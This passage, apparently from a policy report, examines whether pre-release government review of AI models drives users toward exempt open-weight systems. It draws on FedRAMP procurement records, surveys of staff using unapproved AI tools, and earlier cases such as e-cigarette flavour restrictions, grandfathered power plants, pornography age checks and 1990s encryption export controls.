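Rival launches are harder to deal with because they are almost constant. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's share fell by an average of about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, but also by about 21% in four-week periods with no such launch nearby. They found only 310 of these quiet periods, compared with 9,306 cases of a model facing a new rival. Early adopters probably also try new open models sooner. If their exempt use had risen by 2 tasks more than the comparison group's after similar open launches in the past, only 1 of the 3 extra tasks in the example would remain, and d would drop to 2.5%.

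Even a careful comparison would miss some displacement. If the review makes everyone worry about losing access, the comparison group may move to exempt systems too, and the estimate of d will be too low. Gateway data also miss models that people run privately, and OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens, according to Borri and colleagues. Borri and colleagues have the kind of data this method needs, daily use of each model by each anonymised account, but those data end in April 2026, before the American reviews began. Researchers would still have to match newer data to the dates of each review, which the government has not published.

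## How procurement rules steer organisations

Hospitals, banks and government agencies usually have to approve a model before their staff may use it, so they are slow to adopt a new model and about as slow to replace it with an exempt one. The best public record of what such organisations do when an official review delays a product comes from FedRAMP, the American programme for authorising cloud services. Many agencies used services that FedRAMP had not authorised, but the wait was only one of their reasons, and it was far longer than any known delay to an AI model.

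### From approval list to fallback

An organisation typically adopts a model in stages. A department asks for it, then a security team checks where the data will go, who can read it and how the model performs on the organisation's own tasks. Lawyers then agree a contract, and finally the IT department adds the model to a list of approved tools. Careful buyers also test a second supplier's model as a fallback.

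A buyer's security team can't test a model it has no access to, so a late release usually means a late assessment. Published government test results might let the team skip some of its own checks, but officials reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to pause its public reports. A contract can promise a refund if a model becomes unavailable. It may not guarantee a warning, because the law could bar the vendor from giving one, as Forrester's *Total Recall* points out. A fallback model matters most for displacement, because a buyer that has already approved one can switch to it at once.

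Suppose a bank needs 12 weeks to approve a model from a new supplier but only two weeks for a new version from an existing one, and a review delays a closed model by four weeks:

| The bank's position | Exempt model usable after | Closed model usable after, without review | Closed model usable after, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has approved only the closed supplier | 12 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
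| It has approved neither supplier | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 16 weeks |
| It has approved both, with the exempt model as a fallback | 0 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |

In the first case, the bank would gain from choosing the exempt model only if the review lasted more than ten weeks. In the second, the review gives the exempt model a four-week lead, which could win it a multi-year contract if the competition is close. In the third, the bank can use the exempt model during the wait or stay with the closed supplier's previous model.

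### Unauthorised cloud services in American agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011. The program examines whether a cloud service protects government data, not whether an AI model could help an attacker. The White House budget office required all executive agencies to use it by June 2014.

*Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the usual route to FedRAMP authorisation. A company finds an agency willing to sponsor its service and pays an accredited firm to test it. The agency reviews the results and authorises the service for its own use. The FedRAMP office then makes a final check and lists the service so other agencies can reuse the work. Eight companies gave GAO estimates of their costs, which ranged from $300,000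 to $3.7 million.

In a survey for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 of 24 large agencies said they used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised, seven said they did not and two gave no answer. One agency used 90 such services, and the other 14 used 157 between them. The agencies reported 590 FedRAMP authorisations in the same survey, so unauthorised services made up roughly 30% of the total. In a separate survey, 31 of 47 cloud providers said agencies had used their unauthorised services during fiscal 2017.

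Most of the reasons agencies gave had little to do with delay, so that 30% can't be read as the share that delay diverted. Officials at two agencies could not find an authorised provider that met their needs. An official at a third said that compliance cost providers too much. A fourth agency regarded some of its services as private clouds, which the rules exempted if they served a single organisation and ran entirely inside federal facilities. Only one of the officials GAO cites blamed the wait, and the official's agency had issued its own authorisation while the provider went through FedRAMP. An "unauthorised" service could therefore be one that an agency had examined carefully itself. GAO also suggested that agencies used unauthorised services because the budget office did not check whether they complied.

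An agency running an open-weight AI model on its own servers would have qualified for the private-cloud exemption. It would still have had to authorise the system internally, but it could have avoided the FedRAMP queue.

The fall from 15 agencies using unauthorised services to nine in a later count is hard to trust. For early fiscal 2023, nine agencies told the budget office that they used such services and 14 said they used none. The 14 must include the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because neither is among the nine and only the Defense Department reported separately. Yet both told GAO that they had used unauthorised services, though they may have been describing a different period.

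GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that officials at 15 of the 24 agencies had difficulty obtaining authorised services. Eleven of these agencies had been unable to buy a service, or had significantly delayed the purchase, because the vendor could not or would not go through FedRAMP. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had to find another vendor and start again after its first choice gave up its authorisation partway through the purchase. Other agencies sponsored a vendor themselves, looked for partner agencies or, in the only response that resembles displacement, accepted the risk of using an unauthorised provider.

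It is unclear whether an AI review would cause more or less switching than FedRAMP did. Agencies used unauthorised services despite a rule against them, whereas most companies are free to use an open model, so they should switch more easily. But FedRAMP kept agencies waiting for months or years, far longer than the wait for GPT-5.6.

### Faster reviews and their price

Before its recent reforms, FedRAMP took more than a year, and sometimes nearly two, to give final authorisation. Providers of a new service could expect the whole process to take two to three years, according to FedRAMP (2025). By September 2025, FedRAMP had cut its final review to under 30 days.

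GSA (2025) announced that the time for authorisations had fallen to about five weeks. A July update from FedRAMP (2025) gives a similar figure for the typical time in its review queue, but that queue is only the last stage. A company must first find a sponsor, pass the outside test and fix any faults. Even so, the number of services FedRAMP authorised rose from 49 in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk (2025), to 144 in fiscal 2025, including 13 under a new, more automated process called FedRAMP 20x.

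For AI products, the rules on updates may matter more than the first approval. Under FedRAMP, a provider used to need permission for any significant change to an authorised service. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that this took 4 to 12 months. If each new model counted as a significant change, and a developer released one every few weeks, its authorised service would have fallen further behind its latest model with every release. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a system that lets providers notify agencies of such changes instead of asking first.

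Agencies were still complaining in GAO's 2026 audit, where officials at the Small Business Administration called FedRAMP too slow in taking on new technology. GAO also interviewed officials from the US Agency for International Development, which closed in mid-2025, so some of the complaints probably predate the faster reviews. The counts of unauthorised services given above stop in early fiscal 2023, so they cannot show whether quicker approval led agencies to return to authorised services.

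FedRAMP sped up partly by examining less. Its reviewers stopped trying to eliminate all risk and began checking that agencies had enough information to judge the risk themselves. ProPublica reported that staff cuts had left about two dozen employees, and that people who had worked for the programme considered it little more than a rubber stamp. GSA maintains that oversight has become stronger. In the break-even calculation, a shorter review reduces the diversion share, d, but a shallower one also reduces the harm that review prevents, h0 − h1. A government that speeds up review by testing less could therefore lose more from the weaker testing than it gains from the reduced diversion.

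ProPublica's investigation also describes a product that became widely used while it was still under review. In early 2020 the Justice Department authorised GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive data, and soon deployed it. Other agencies and defence contractors followed while FedRAMP spent most of five years trying to find out how Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. Its reviewers never got the detail they wanted, but they approved the product in December 2024, largely because so much of the government already used it.

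Agencies could use GCC High while it was under review, so they had no reason to go elsewhere, but this left the reviewers with little power to refuse it. Officials reviewing an AI model before release do not face that problem, because no customer depends on the model yet.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

Employees can also bypass their employer's approval process. The broadest academic evidence comes from a survey by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. About 58% of employees regularly used AI tools at work, according to a summary of the survey in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Of those, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools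 from their employer, so at least 12% used both.

In the survey, 44% of respondents also said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% said they had concealed their use of AI. The 44% may include employees who used only approved tools, since pasting confidential data into an approved tool could also break policy.

Commercial surveys often use an even looser measure. In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees, 76% had used "personally sourced" AI tools for work, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. But 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones, so many of them may have broken no rule. Canadian public servants seem to be in a similar position. KPMG (2025) found that 22% of public-sector organisations had adopted AI, while half of the public servants who used AI at work relied on publicly available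 tools. Many staff apparently bring their own tools because their employer doesn't provide any.

There is less evidence about staff who find the approved tools too slow or weak. In a survey of British technology professionals by the recruitment company SThree, 27% described unapproved tools as faster and easier to use, and 22% considered approved systems inefficient, TechRound reported. In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, 44% of office workers said they used AI tools to avoid constraints in company-approved software, according to Digital Today. Neither survey shows how many of these people would have followed the rules if the approved tools had been better.

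Interviews show motives more clearly, though they cover very few people. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked for companies that prohibited generative AI, and some of them used it secretly. Another participant, whose company allowed some use, described their own use to the employer only in general terms for fear of new restrictions. A participant who sometimes supervised colleagues had knowingly ignored their AI use when their work improved. Because generative AI could make a large difference to their work, these professionals had more to lose from a ban than most employees, who would probably take fewer risks.

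Like the Gartner survey, these surveys are poor evidence of displacement, because many of the free public tools were probably closed chatbots such as ChatGPT. An employee whose company has not approved ChatGPT can use it through a personal account, but a model still under government review is not available that way. Employees who refuse to wait for it must choose another model, and the closed chatbot they already use at home is a more obvious choice than an open-weight one.

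### What companies did after June 2026

Companies had more reason to reconsider their suppliers after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Forrester thought most enterprises had not built enough around the model to be hurt, but warned that a later suspension could do more damage.

Forrester advised against simply replacing an American model with a European or Chinese one, since that would exchange dependence on one government for dependence on another. It recommended software that can reroute work between providers, fallback models tested in advance, and a list of every process tied to a single model. But it also suggested exploring locally run models, and providers in other regions as a backup. A company that took all this advice might move from the first row of the bank table to the third. It could then switch to an exempt system within hours the next time a model was late,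 even though it had not yet done so.

Some start-up founders sounded readier to change. The withdrawal was a pivotal moment for Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music company Stems Labs, according to a PYMNTS summary of a report by the news agency AFP. It helped convince him that open-source alternatives deserved more consideration, though that is far from buying servers to run them. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, said that a business built on one proprietary model becomes much less reliable if access can suddenly stop. These views don't contradict Forrester's, because a start-up can build a new model into its product within days while a large company is still assessing it.

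The usage figure in the same article doesn't show that the restrictions had an effect. The combined share of OpenRouter's tokens held by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% by June. Their share of input tokens was already 33% in the week of 2 to 8 June, before Anthropic released Fable 5.

People who sell products for self-hosting expect it to become more common. Kevin Cochrane, chief marketing officer of the cloud provider Vultr, predicted that companies would run about 20% of their AI work on open models on infrastructure they control, and buy the rest from frontier developers. According to Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?*, that 20% would involve their most confidential data, such as clinical trial records. Boris Renski, whose company Apelogic makes tools for open-source AI agents, advised even committed Claude or GPT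 customers to run an open model so that they could bargain over price.

Companies would have privacy and bargaining power as reasons to self-host even without government review, so one that self-hosted for either reason would not count as displaced, though it would have an exempt model ready when a review came. John Mao of the data company Vast Data doubted that customers care much about open weights themselves if they have assurances about how a supplier uses their data. A closed developer could therefore keep some of these customers by offering better terms.

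The payment records described earlier contain little evidence of a rush to leave, but they are a poor guide to self-hosting. A better test would be whether spending on rented servers and hosted open models rose more after 12 June at companies that had used Fable 5 than at other companies.

### Buyers who shut exempt systems out

Approval lists can also keep exempt models out. Four of the blind and low-vision professionals worked for companies that allowed only models that had passed an internal check. Forrester advises buyers to ask software suppliers which AI models their products contain, how they choose them and when they change them. A buyer with that information can refuse a product built on a model it considers insufficiently tested.

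Several governments have banned particular products from official devices. In early 2025, Texas prohibited the DeepSeek app on state-issued devices, and Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. These bans take away one of the exempt systems that the affected public servants might have turned to during a review.

Public servants can still use DeepSeek on their own phones despite the bans. A ban on an app may also leave the same weights available through an American hosting company or inside another supplier's product. That gap is less serious if the main worry is data reaching China than if it is what the model can do, because, as Mao points out, a downloaded model has no connection to the laboratory that made it.

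Private companies have to consider that the bans might spread. Shekar Ayyar, chief executive of the networking company Arrcus, told Fierce Network that a business standardising on a Chinese open model risked a repeat of what happened with Huawei, when Western companies abruptly lost the right to use its technology. China might also restrict access, since its Ministry of Commerce was reportedly considering export controls on model weights. Existing copies would keep working, but their users might not get newer versions. Choosing a Chinese model therefore may not protect a buyer from sudden government intervention.

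### Whether passing a review wins customers

Official approval seems to bring cloud services more business. By April 2023 the 24 large agencies held 1,478 authorisations for services on a list of about 300, or roughly five agencies per service. In fiscal 2025 agencies reused existing authorisations 350 times. According to ProPublica, even GCC High's listing as "in process" amounted to free advertising for Microsoft.

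But agencies were supposed to buy authorised services, so these figures mainly show that a compulsory approval opens a market, not that buyers would pay for the extra assurance if they had a choice. Keeping an authorisation can also cost more than the federal business justifies, which is why one vendor withdrew from the housing department's purchase.

AI products have started to go through the same process. In August 2025, GSA (2025) began prioritising conversational AI services for FedRAMP review if federal workers wanted them and they could meet the requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on FedRAMP's published priority list, with demand from more than five large agencies. Eight months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface had been authorised at the "moderate" level, which covers data whose loss could do serious harm. Agencies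 were interested before the approval, so the review probably removed an obstacle for customers who already wanted the product. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that the faster route has now opened to cloud services more widely, so any advantage over competitors may be brief.

There is no comparable record of customers choosing a model because it had passed a pre-deployment review of its dangerous capabilities. FedRAMP authorisation is no substitute for such a review, because a service can protect its customers' data while its model helps someone else write an attack. Buyers who care about misuse would need to know what the government tested and what it found. While officials keep the results private, buyers can infer at most that the government did not stop the release.

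## Earlier technologies in which an exempt product competed with a regulated one

Nobody has measured how many users leave a frontier model because of a review, but governments have often regulated one product while exempting a close substitute. In most of the six cases below, people or companies made some use of the exempt product. Only the e-cigarette case offers reasonable evidence that total harm rose, and that evidence mainly concerns young adults.

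### The flavour policy that spared disposables

E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. The liquid comes in replaceable cartridges, refillable tanks or prefilled disposable devices. In January 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would prioritise enforcement against cartridges in flavours other than tobacco and menthol, to reduce use by young people. The policy initially left out disposables and tanks (*Youth Use of e-Cigarette Flavor and Device Combinations and Brands*), so customers who could no longer buy mango cartridges could switch to mango disposables.

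Retail sales of the targeted cartridges stopped, while sales of fruit and mint disposables rose, according to *E-cigarette Unit Sales by Product and Flavor Type, and Top-Selling Brands*. *e-Cigarette Tobacco Flavors, Public Health, and Toxicity* reports that disposables rose from 29.9% of units sold in February 2020 to 49.6% in July 2022. Total sales were 46.6% higher in December 2022 than in January 2020. These national figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much the market would have grown without the policy.

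Adults seem to have switched devices to keep using fruit flavours. In the national survey data behind *Use of Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems or Cigarette Smoking*, fewer adult users chose fruit-flavoured cartridges in 2020 than in 2019 and more chose fruit-flavoured disposables, so overall use of fruit flavours stayed about the same. The study found no evidence that people who had used the targeted products became less likely to quit cigarettes, or more likely to return to them, than people who had used exempt ones. The exemption may have helped by giving people who wanted a fruit flavour an alternative to smoking.

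The exempt product may have been somewhat worse for those who switched. Young adults who switched to disposables became more dependent on e-cigarettes, according to *Health Risks Associated with Adopting New-Generation Disposable Products Among Young Adults*. But people whose dependence was already growing may have been the most likely to switch, so the device may not explain all the increase.

### Synthetic nicotine and unauthorised sales

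In July 2020 the FDA told several makers of disposable e-cigarettes, including Puff Bar, to take their flavoured products off the market. Puff Bar disappeared and then returned with synthetic nicotine (*Impact of the Food and Drug Administration enforcement policy on flavored e-cigarettes*). The FDA's authority at the time covered only nicotine derived from tobacco, so it could not regulate the new version. Congress later extended the law to synthetic nicotine. At least one manufacturer then launched products containing a nicotine-like chemical that the law did not cover (Kenkel and Phillips, 2026, *Illegal markets for cigarettes and e-cigarettes*). Other companies responded to FDA warning letters by relaunching their products under new brand names.

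The FDA also reviews new tobacco products before sale, which is a closer parallel to reviewing AI models than the flavour policy is. E-cigarettes already on the market in August 2016 could stay on sale for a year if their manufacturers applied for authorisation by 9 September 2020. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised 45 e-cigarette products, while shops were selling more than 6,000 without authorisation (Ali, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026, *E-Cigarette Directory Laws, Sales, and Product Availability From 3 Early-Adopting US States*).

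Products authorised by the FDA made up 14% of e-cigarette sales in American convenience stores in 2024. The other 86% mixes several kinds of product, much as the count of unauthorised cloud services did under FedRAMP, so it doesn't measure the share of sales that regulation diverted to unauthorised products. Some manufacturers were still waiting for a decision or contesting one in court, and the FDA tends not to act against them. Others had never applied, or kept selling after a refusal. The best-selling brand, owned by the large cigarette company Reynolds American, had 32% of the market. Since all authorised products together had 14%, more than half of that brand's sales must have been unauthorised.

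Enforcement has been weak. Kenkel and Phillips count more than 1,500 FDA warning letters but only 281 cases in which the agency sought a fine from a manufacturer or retailer. The maximum fine for a single violation is $21,348, although the FDA can seek more for some intentional violations. The two leading Chinese-made brands, neither authorised, grew from 4% to 20% of convenience-store sales between 2022 and 2024.

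Several states published lists of the e-cigarettes that shops may sell. Ali and colleagues studied the first three, Alabama, Oklahoma and Louisiana, using checkout data to compare each with a weighted mix of other states. They found no effect on the amount of nicotine sold in e-cigarettes in Alabama and Oklahoma. In Louisiana, that amount fell to 63% below the comparison level by July 2024, but the gap had closed by April 2025.

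Products missing from the lists still accounted for 92% of nicotine sales in Alabama that month, 54% in Oklahoma and 52% in Louisiana. Oklahoma imposed no penalties, but Alabama and Louisiana could fine manufacturers $1,000 a day, so having a fine in law was evidently not enough to stop these sales. The data exclude online sellers and specialist vape shops, so some of Louisiana's temporary fall may have been customers buying there instead.

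### From vaping to smoking

Cigarettes are also a substitute for e-cigarettes, and a much more dangerous one. Several states have restricted sales of flavoured e-cigarettes more broadly than the FDA did in 2020, so researchers can compare those states with states that did not.

Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre (2024), in *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use*, used surveys of 376,963 Americans aged 18 to 29 from 2016 to 2023. They compared changes in vaping and smoking in states that restricted flavored e-cigarette sales with changes in other states, adjusting for taxes, other tobacco rules and the pandemic. In their preferred estimates, which use the 31 states with vaping data for every relevant year, the restrictions were associated with a fall of 3.6 percentage points in daily vaping and a rise of 2.2 points in daily smoking, relative to the trend in other states.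 When they weighted the sample to match the population, the fall in vaping was 3.4 points and the rise in smoking was 3.0 points.

These results imply between 0.61 and 0.88 extra daily smokers for each daily vaper lost. Whether that is a net harm depends on how dangerous vaping is compared with smoking. Friedman and colleagues cite a survey in which the average expert put vaping's effect on healthy life expectancy at 37% of smoking's, and the median expert at 25%. If the harm of one daily smoker is 1, the change in harm for each daily vaper lost is:

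extra smokers × 1 − 0.37

The break-even is therefore 0.37 extra smokers per vaper lost, or 0.25 using the median expert's figure. Both estimates are well above these values, so the restrictions appear to have done more harm than good in this age group. This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the 95% interval for the rise in smoking goes as low as 1.0 point. If vaping fell by 3.6 points, that rise would give a ratio of about 0.28, which is above the 0.25 break-even but below the 0.37 one.

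*State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in six states that restricted e-cigarette flavors. Among people aged 18 to 24, smoking in 2023 was 3.2 percentage points higher than expected from the trend in other states. Among high-school students, it was 1.8 points higher than expected in 2021, but there was no clear difference by 2023. Among adults aged 25 and over, vaping in 2023 was 1.2 points lower than expected, and smoking did not detectably change. The restrictions may therefore have reduced harm among older adults even if they increased it among younger people.

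Although smoking among 18- to 24-year-olds was "higher than expected" in the states with restrictions, it still fell, from an average of 6.7% in 2019 to 3.8% in 2023. In the other states, it fell from 12.1% to 6.3%. The second fall is twice as large in percentage points, but the proportional falls are close, at 43% and 48%. If smoking in the restricting states had fallen by the same proportion as elsewhere, it would have reached 3.5%, only 0.3 points below the actual figure. Much of the apparent substitution could therefore come from measuring the change in percentage points when the two groups of states started at such different levels.

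Friedman and colleagues checked for this problem by dropping the ten states with the highest initial smoking rates and still found a rise. They also cite a review of other e-cigarette policies, such as taxes and minimum ages, in which 16 of 18 studies found an increase in smoking. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is less certain.

The details of a restriction seem to matter a good deal. Maryland's rule exempted menthol and the refillable devices that many adults prefer, so people who wanted to keep vaping had a legal way to do so. Friedman and colleagues found that both vaping and smoking fell in Maryland, but it is only one state, and something else may have caused the difference.

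A broad ban can also work better than a narrow one if people turn to the exempt products. Massachusetts restricted all flavoured tobacco products, including menthol cigarettes, and sales fell in every category. New Jersey restricted only e-cigarettes, and sales of one group of flavoured cigars rose several-fold, according to *The impact of two state-level approaches to restricting the sale*. These results are compatible with Maryland's because Maryland exempted some e-cigarettes, while New Jersey exempted products that people burn.

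When states restricted flavoured e-cigarettes, many users did not switch to tobacco-flavoured ones, which remained legal. *Evaluation of Statewide Restrictions on Flavored e-Cigarette Sales in the US* found that sales of tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes rose in Washington, New York and Rhode Island, but by only the equivalent of 41 to 49% of the fall in total sales. Restrictions also seem to deter people from starting. A study summarised in *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* found that the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who took up vaping roughly halved in states with bans.

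Kenkel and Phillips suggest that the illegal market might be better for public health than strict enforcement, because cigarettes are so much more harmful than the unauthorised products. Adult smokers use some of these products to quit, and might go back to cigarettes if they could buy only the authorised ones. The authorities' failure to stop people using unreviewed products may therefore have kept some of them from returning to a more harmful one.

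### Old power plants

New Source Review, a programme that grew out of the Clean Air Act of 1970, required new American coal plants to install costly pollution controls but exempted existing plants. *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) describes this as a common kind of rule, in which the standard depends on when a product or plant entered service. Exempting older ones is often called grandfathering.

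Any switching between old and new power plants depends on their owners, because electricity customers do not choose which plants supply them. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* explains that pollution controls could increase pollution by making new plants more expensive, since an owner may then keep an old, dirty plant in service longer or run it harder.

Suppose an old plant emits 10 units of pollution a year, a new one would emit 6 without controls, and a new one with controls would emit 1. If the rule leads the owner to delay replacement by five years, the old plant emits 20 more units in that time than a new, uncontrolled plant would have. The controlled plant then emits 5 fewer units a year than the uncontrolled one, so it offsets the extra 20 units after four years, and the rule reduces total pollution from then on.

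Studies of rules that exempt existing equipment have generally found that they delay its replacement, and in some cases that they slow environmental progress. The evidence on New Source Review is less alarming. Existing plants lost their exemption if the owner made "major modifications", which gave owners a reason to avoid investing in them. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* tested whether owners invested less, and whether the plants became less efficient and dirtier as a result. It found some evidence that the risk of enforcement reduced capital spending, but no discernible effect on how the plants operated.

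AI review works the same way if it applies only to new models and leaves older ones on sale. But an old coal plant is usually dirtier than its replacement, whereas an old AI model is usually less capable and so less useful to an attacker. The modification rule may be the more relevant warning. If substantially updating an exempt model made it subject to review, its developer might put off updates, including ones that would improve its safeguards.

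### Child seats on aircraft

The child-seat rule that the FAA rejected in 2005 is the only one of the six that never took effect, so nobody could observe how many families would have driven instead of flying. Both analyses described earlier are therefore projections.

If about 14% of affected families had driven, as the FAA assumed, the rule would have increased deaths under both analyses, since even the higher break-even, which Newman, Johnston and Grossman estimated in 2003, was only 5 to 10%. If only 3% had driven, the rule would have reduced deaths under the 2003 analysis but increased them under the other. Both break-evens are low because flying is already so safe that a few extra road journeys would cancel the gain from the seats.

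### Age checks on pornography sites

Since January 2023, Louisiana has required websites whose content is more than one-third pornographic to verify that visitors are adults. Many other states have passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest site, introduced checks in Louisiana but blocked visitors from nearly all the other states with such laws rather than collect the more intrusive proof they required. XVideos, its largest competitor, is based in the Czech Republic and did not comply. Users could therefore switch to a site that did not check their age.

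Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured the response with Google search data from January 2022 to October 2024. They estimated what searches in each state would have been without the law from the pattern in states that had no such law. They also published their main hypotheses and method in advance, and then checked the results against 3,200 estimates made with other reasonable choices of dates, states and statistical methods. Over the three months after a law took effect:

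| Search term | Change relative to estimate without the law |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN (software that can disguise a user's location) | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so the first two percentages are close in size but represent very different numbers of searches. If Pornhub started with 300 searches and XVideos with 100, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48. Total searches for the two sites fell by 105, about two thirds of Pornhub's loss. If all of XVideos's gain came from Pornhub, the diversion share was 48/300, or 16%.

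The full figure could be much higher, because the two sites had only about 40% of the market and some people may have moved to smaller ones. Others presumably used a VPN to keep visiting Pornhub, which would not count as a move to an exempt site. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), the journal version of the study, concludes that the laws probably reduced overall consumption.

In most states the study measures the effect of losing Pornhub altogether, not of an age check that users could complete. Louisiana is the exception, since Pornhub stayed there and the state's system could confirm a visitor's age without revealing their identity. Searches for Pornhub still fell there by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, almost the same as the average across all the states, so even a fairly private check seems to have put many people off. Searches for VPNs did not clearly rise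 in Louisiana over the whole period, perhaps because nobody there needed one to reach the site.

None of this shows whether total harm rose. Google's data do not separate adults from children, whom the laws aim to protect, and searches are an imperfect measure of visits. Companies that complied have reported losing 80% or more of their traffic, which suggests that search data understate their losses. Harm to children also depends on whether the non-complying sites show them worse material, which the study did not measure.

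### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Before late 1996, American companies needed permission to export encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits, because the government classed it as a munition. From late 1996, a company could export 56-bit products if it submitted a plan for adding "recovery" features, which let someone other than the user unlock the data, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. A 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. Foreign products were exempt from these rules and could offer longer keys with fewer conditions.

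*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries as of June 1999, 149 more than a December 1997 survey had found. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption methods with keys longer than 56 bits. The researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. Some foreign companies' websites warned customers that buying American products could mean red tape and weak encryption.

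The best example of lost business involves Brokat, a German company that entered online banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software and was starting to sell other products for online commerce. The controls may therefore have cost American companies sales of software that had little to do with encryption.

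But the survey counted products, not sales, and could not estimate how many products would have existed without the controls. Demand for encryption was growing everywhere as the internet grew. Hoffman and colleagues found products by searching the web and asking on mailing lists, so part of the increase reflects products they had previously missed. For example, five of Mexico's six products came from a company founded in 1996 that the earlier survey had not listed. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for some of the work.

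A 1996 government study found that American software still dominated world markets, and a 1997 survey listed 963 American encryption products and 656 foreign ones. Foreign competitors were growing, but there was no clear sign that most customers had switched to them.

Total harm is hard to define here, because strong foreign encryption made messages harder for American intelligence agencies to read but also made fraud less likely for banks. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes how, in January 2000, the government largely replaced its limits on the strength of exported encryption with a review before sale, reports afterwards, and licences for sensitive buyers such as foreign governments and armed forces. American companies could then sell a competitive product once it had passed review. The earlier rules had given customers a much stronger reason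 to leave, because they made American companies sell a worse product indefinitely.

### Licensed online gambling

Many countries license online gambling sites that accept rules such as identity checks, limits on advertising and tools for customers who want to stop. Unlicensed foreign sites offer much the same games without those rules. Regulators often track the "channelisation rate", the share of gambling that takes place on licensed sites.

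The share of gambling that takes place on licensed sites depends heavily on whether a regulator counts people or money. Suppose that 90 of 100 gamblers use licensed sites and spend €100 a month each, while the other 10 use unlicensed sites and spend €900 each. The licensed share is 90% by people but 50% by money. If the heaviest gamblers are the most likely to come to harm, a regulator who counted only people would miss most of the problem.

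A channelisation rate does not measure the effect of regulation. Some customers of unlicensed sites would have used them whatever the rules were, and a licensing system may draw people away from such sites by giving them a legal alternative. To isolate the effect of one rule, such as a deposit limit, researchers would need a difference-in-differences comparison with a jurisdiction that did not change its rules.

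### Comparing the conditions

The table compares the cases on the conditions that seem to matter most. E-cigarettes appear twice because users could switch either to another e-cigarette or to cigarettes.

| Move to the exempt product | Closeness of substitute | Cost of switching | Enforcement against the exempt route | Hazard of the exempt product | Did total harm rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
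| Flavoured cartridges to disposables | Very close | Low | Weak | Similar or somewhat higher | No clear evidence |
| E-cigarettes to cigarettes | Fairly close | Low | None, since cigarettes are legal | Much higher | Probably, among young adults |
| New power plants to old ones | Same electricity | Low in the short run | Limits on major modifications | Higher | No clear evidence |
| Flying to driving | Close for shorter trips | Hours of driving | None | Much higher | Projected to rise |
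| Complying to non-complying pornography sites | Very close | Almost none | Weak against foreign sites | Unknown | Unknown |
| American to foreign encryption | Close, sometimes better | Moderate | None abroad | Depends on whose risk counts | Unknown |
| Licensed to unlicensed gambling | Very close | Low | Varies by country | Probably higher | Unknown |

People were more likely to switch to the exempt product when it was a close substitute and switching was easy, but total harm depended more on how dangerous it was compared with the regulated one. E-cigarette users readily replaced cartridges with disposables, apparently with little effect on smoking. The argument that regulation caused net harm is strongest where the exempt product was far more dangerous, as with cigarettes and driving.

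Exempt AI models are close substitutes for some work but not all. For routine programming or translation, a cheap open-weight model may do nearly as well as the newest closed one. Open models are weaker substitutes for difficult security work, where AISI put them four to seven months behind. Reviewed models also have a competitor that most of the earlier products lacked: the same developer's previous model, which remains available without the review.

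How hard it is to switch products varies more among AI users than it did among users in most of these cases. OpenRouter's customers can switch models much as visitors switch websites, while for a bank, switching is closer to replacing a power plant.

Enforcement against the exempt route is weaker for open-weight models than in any of the cases where the exempt product was illegal, because the American framework deliberately exempts them. Governments would also find these models harder to control if they tried. The FDA failed to keep unauthorised e-cigarettes out of ordinary shops even though customs officers can seize shipments, and a model's weights can be downloaded across borders. Many of the foreign products in the encryption survey were also easy to obtain over the internet.

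Exempt AI systems are also already available, so users who want to switch during a review do not have to wait for a new industry to develop. Brokat, by contrast, needed several years to build its position.

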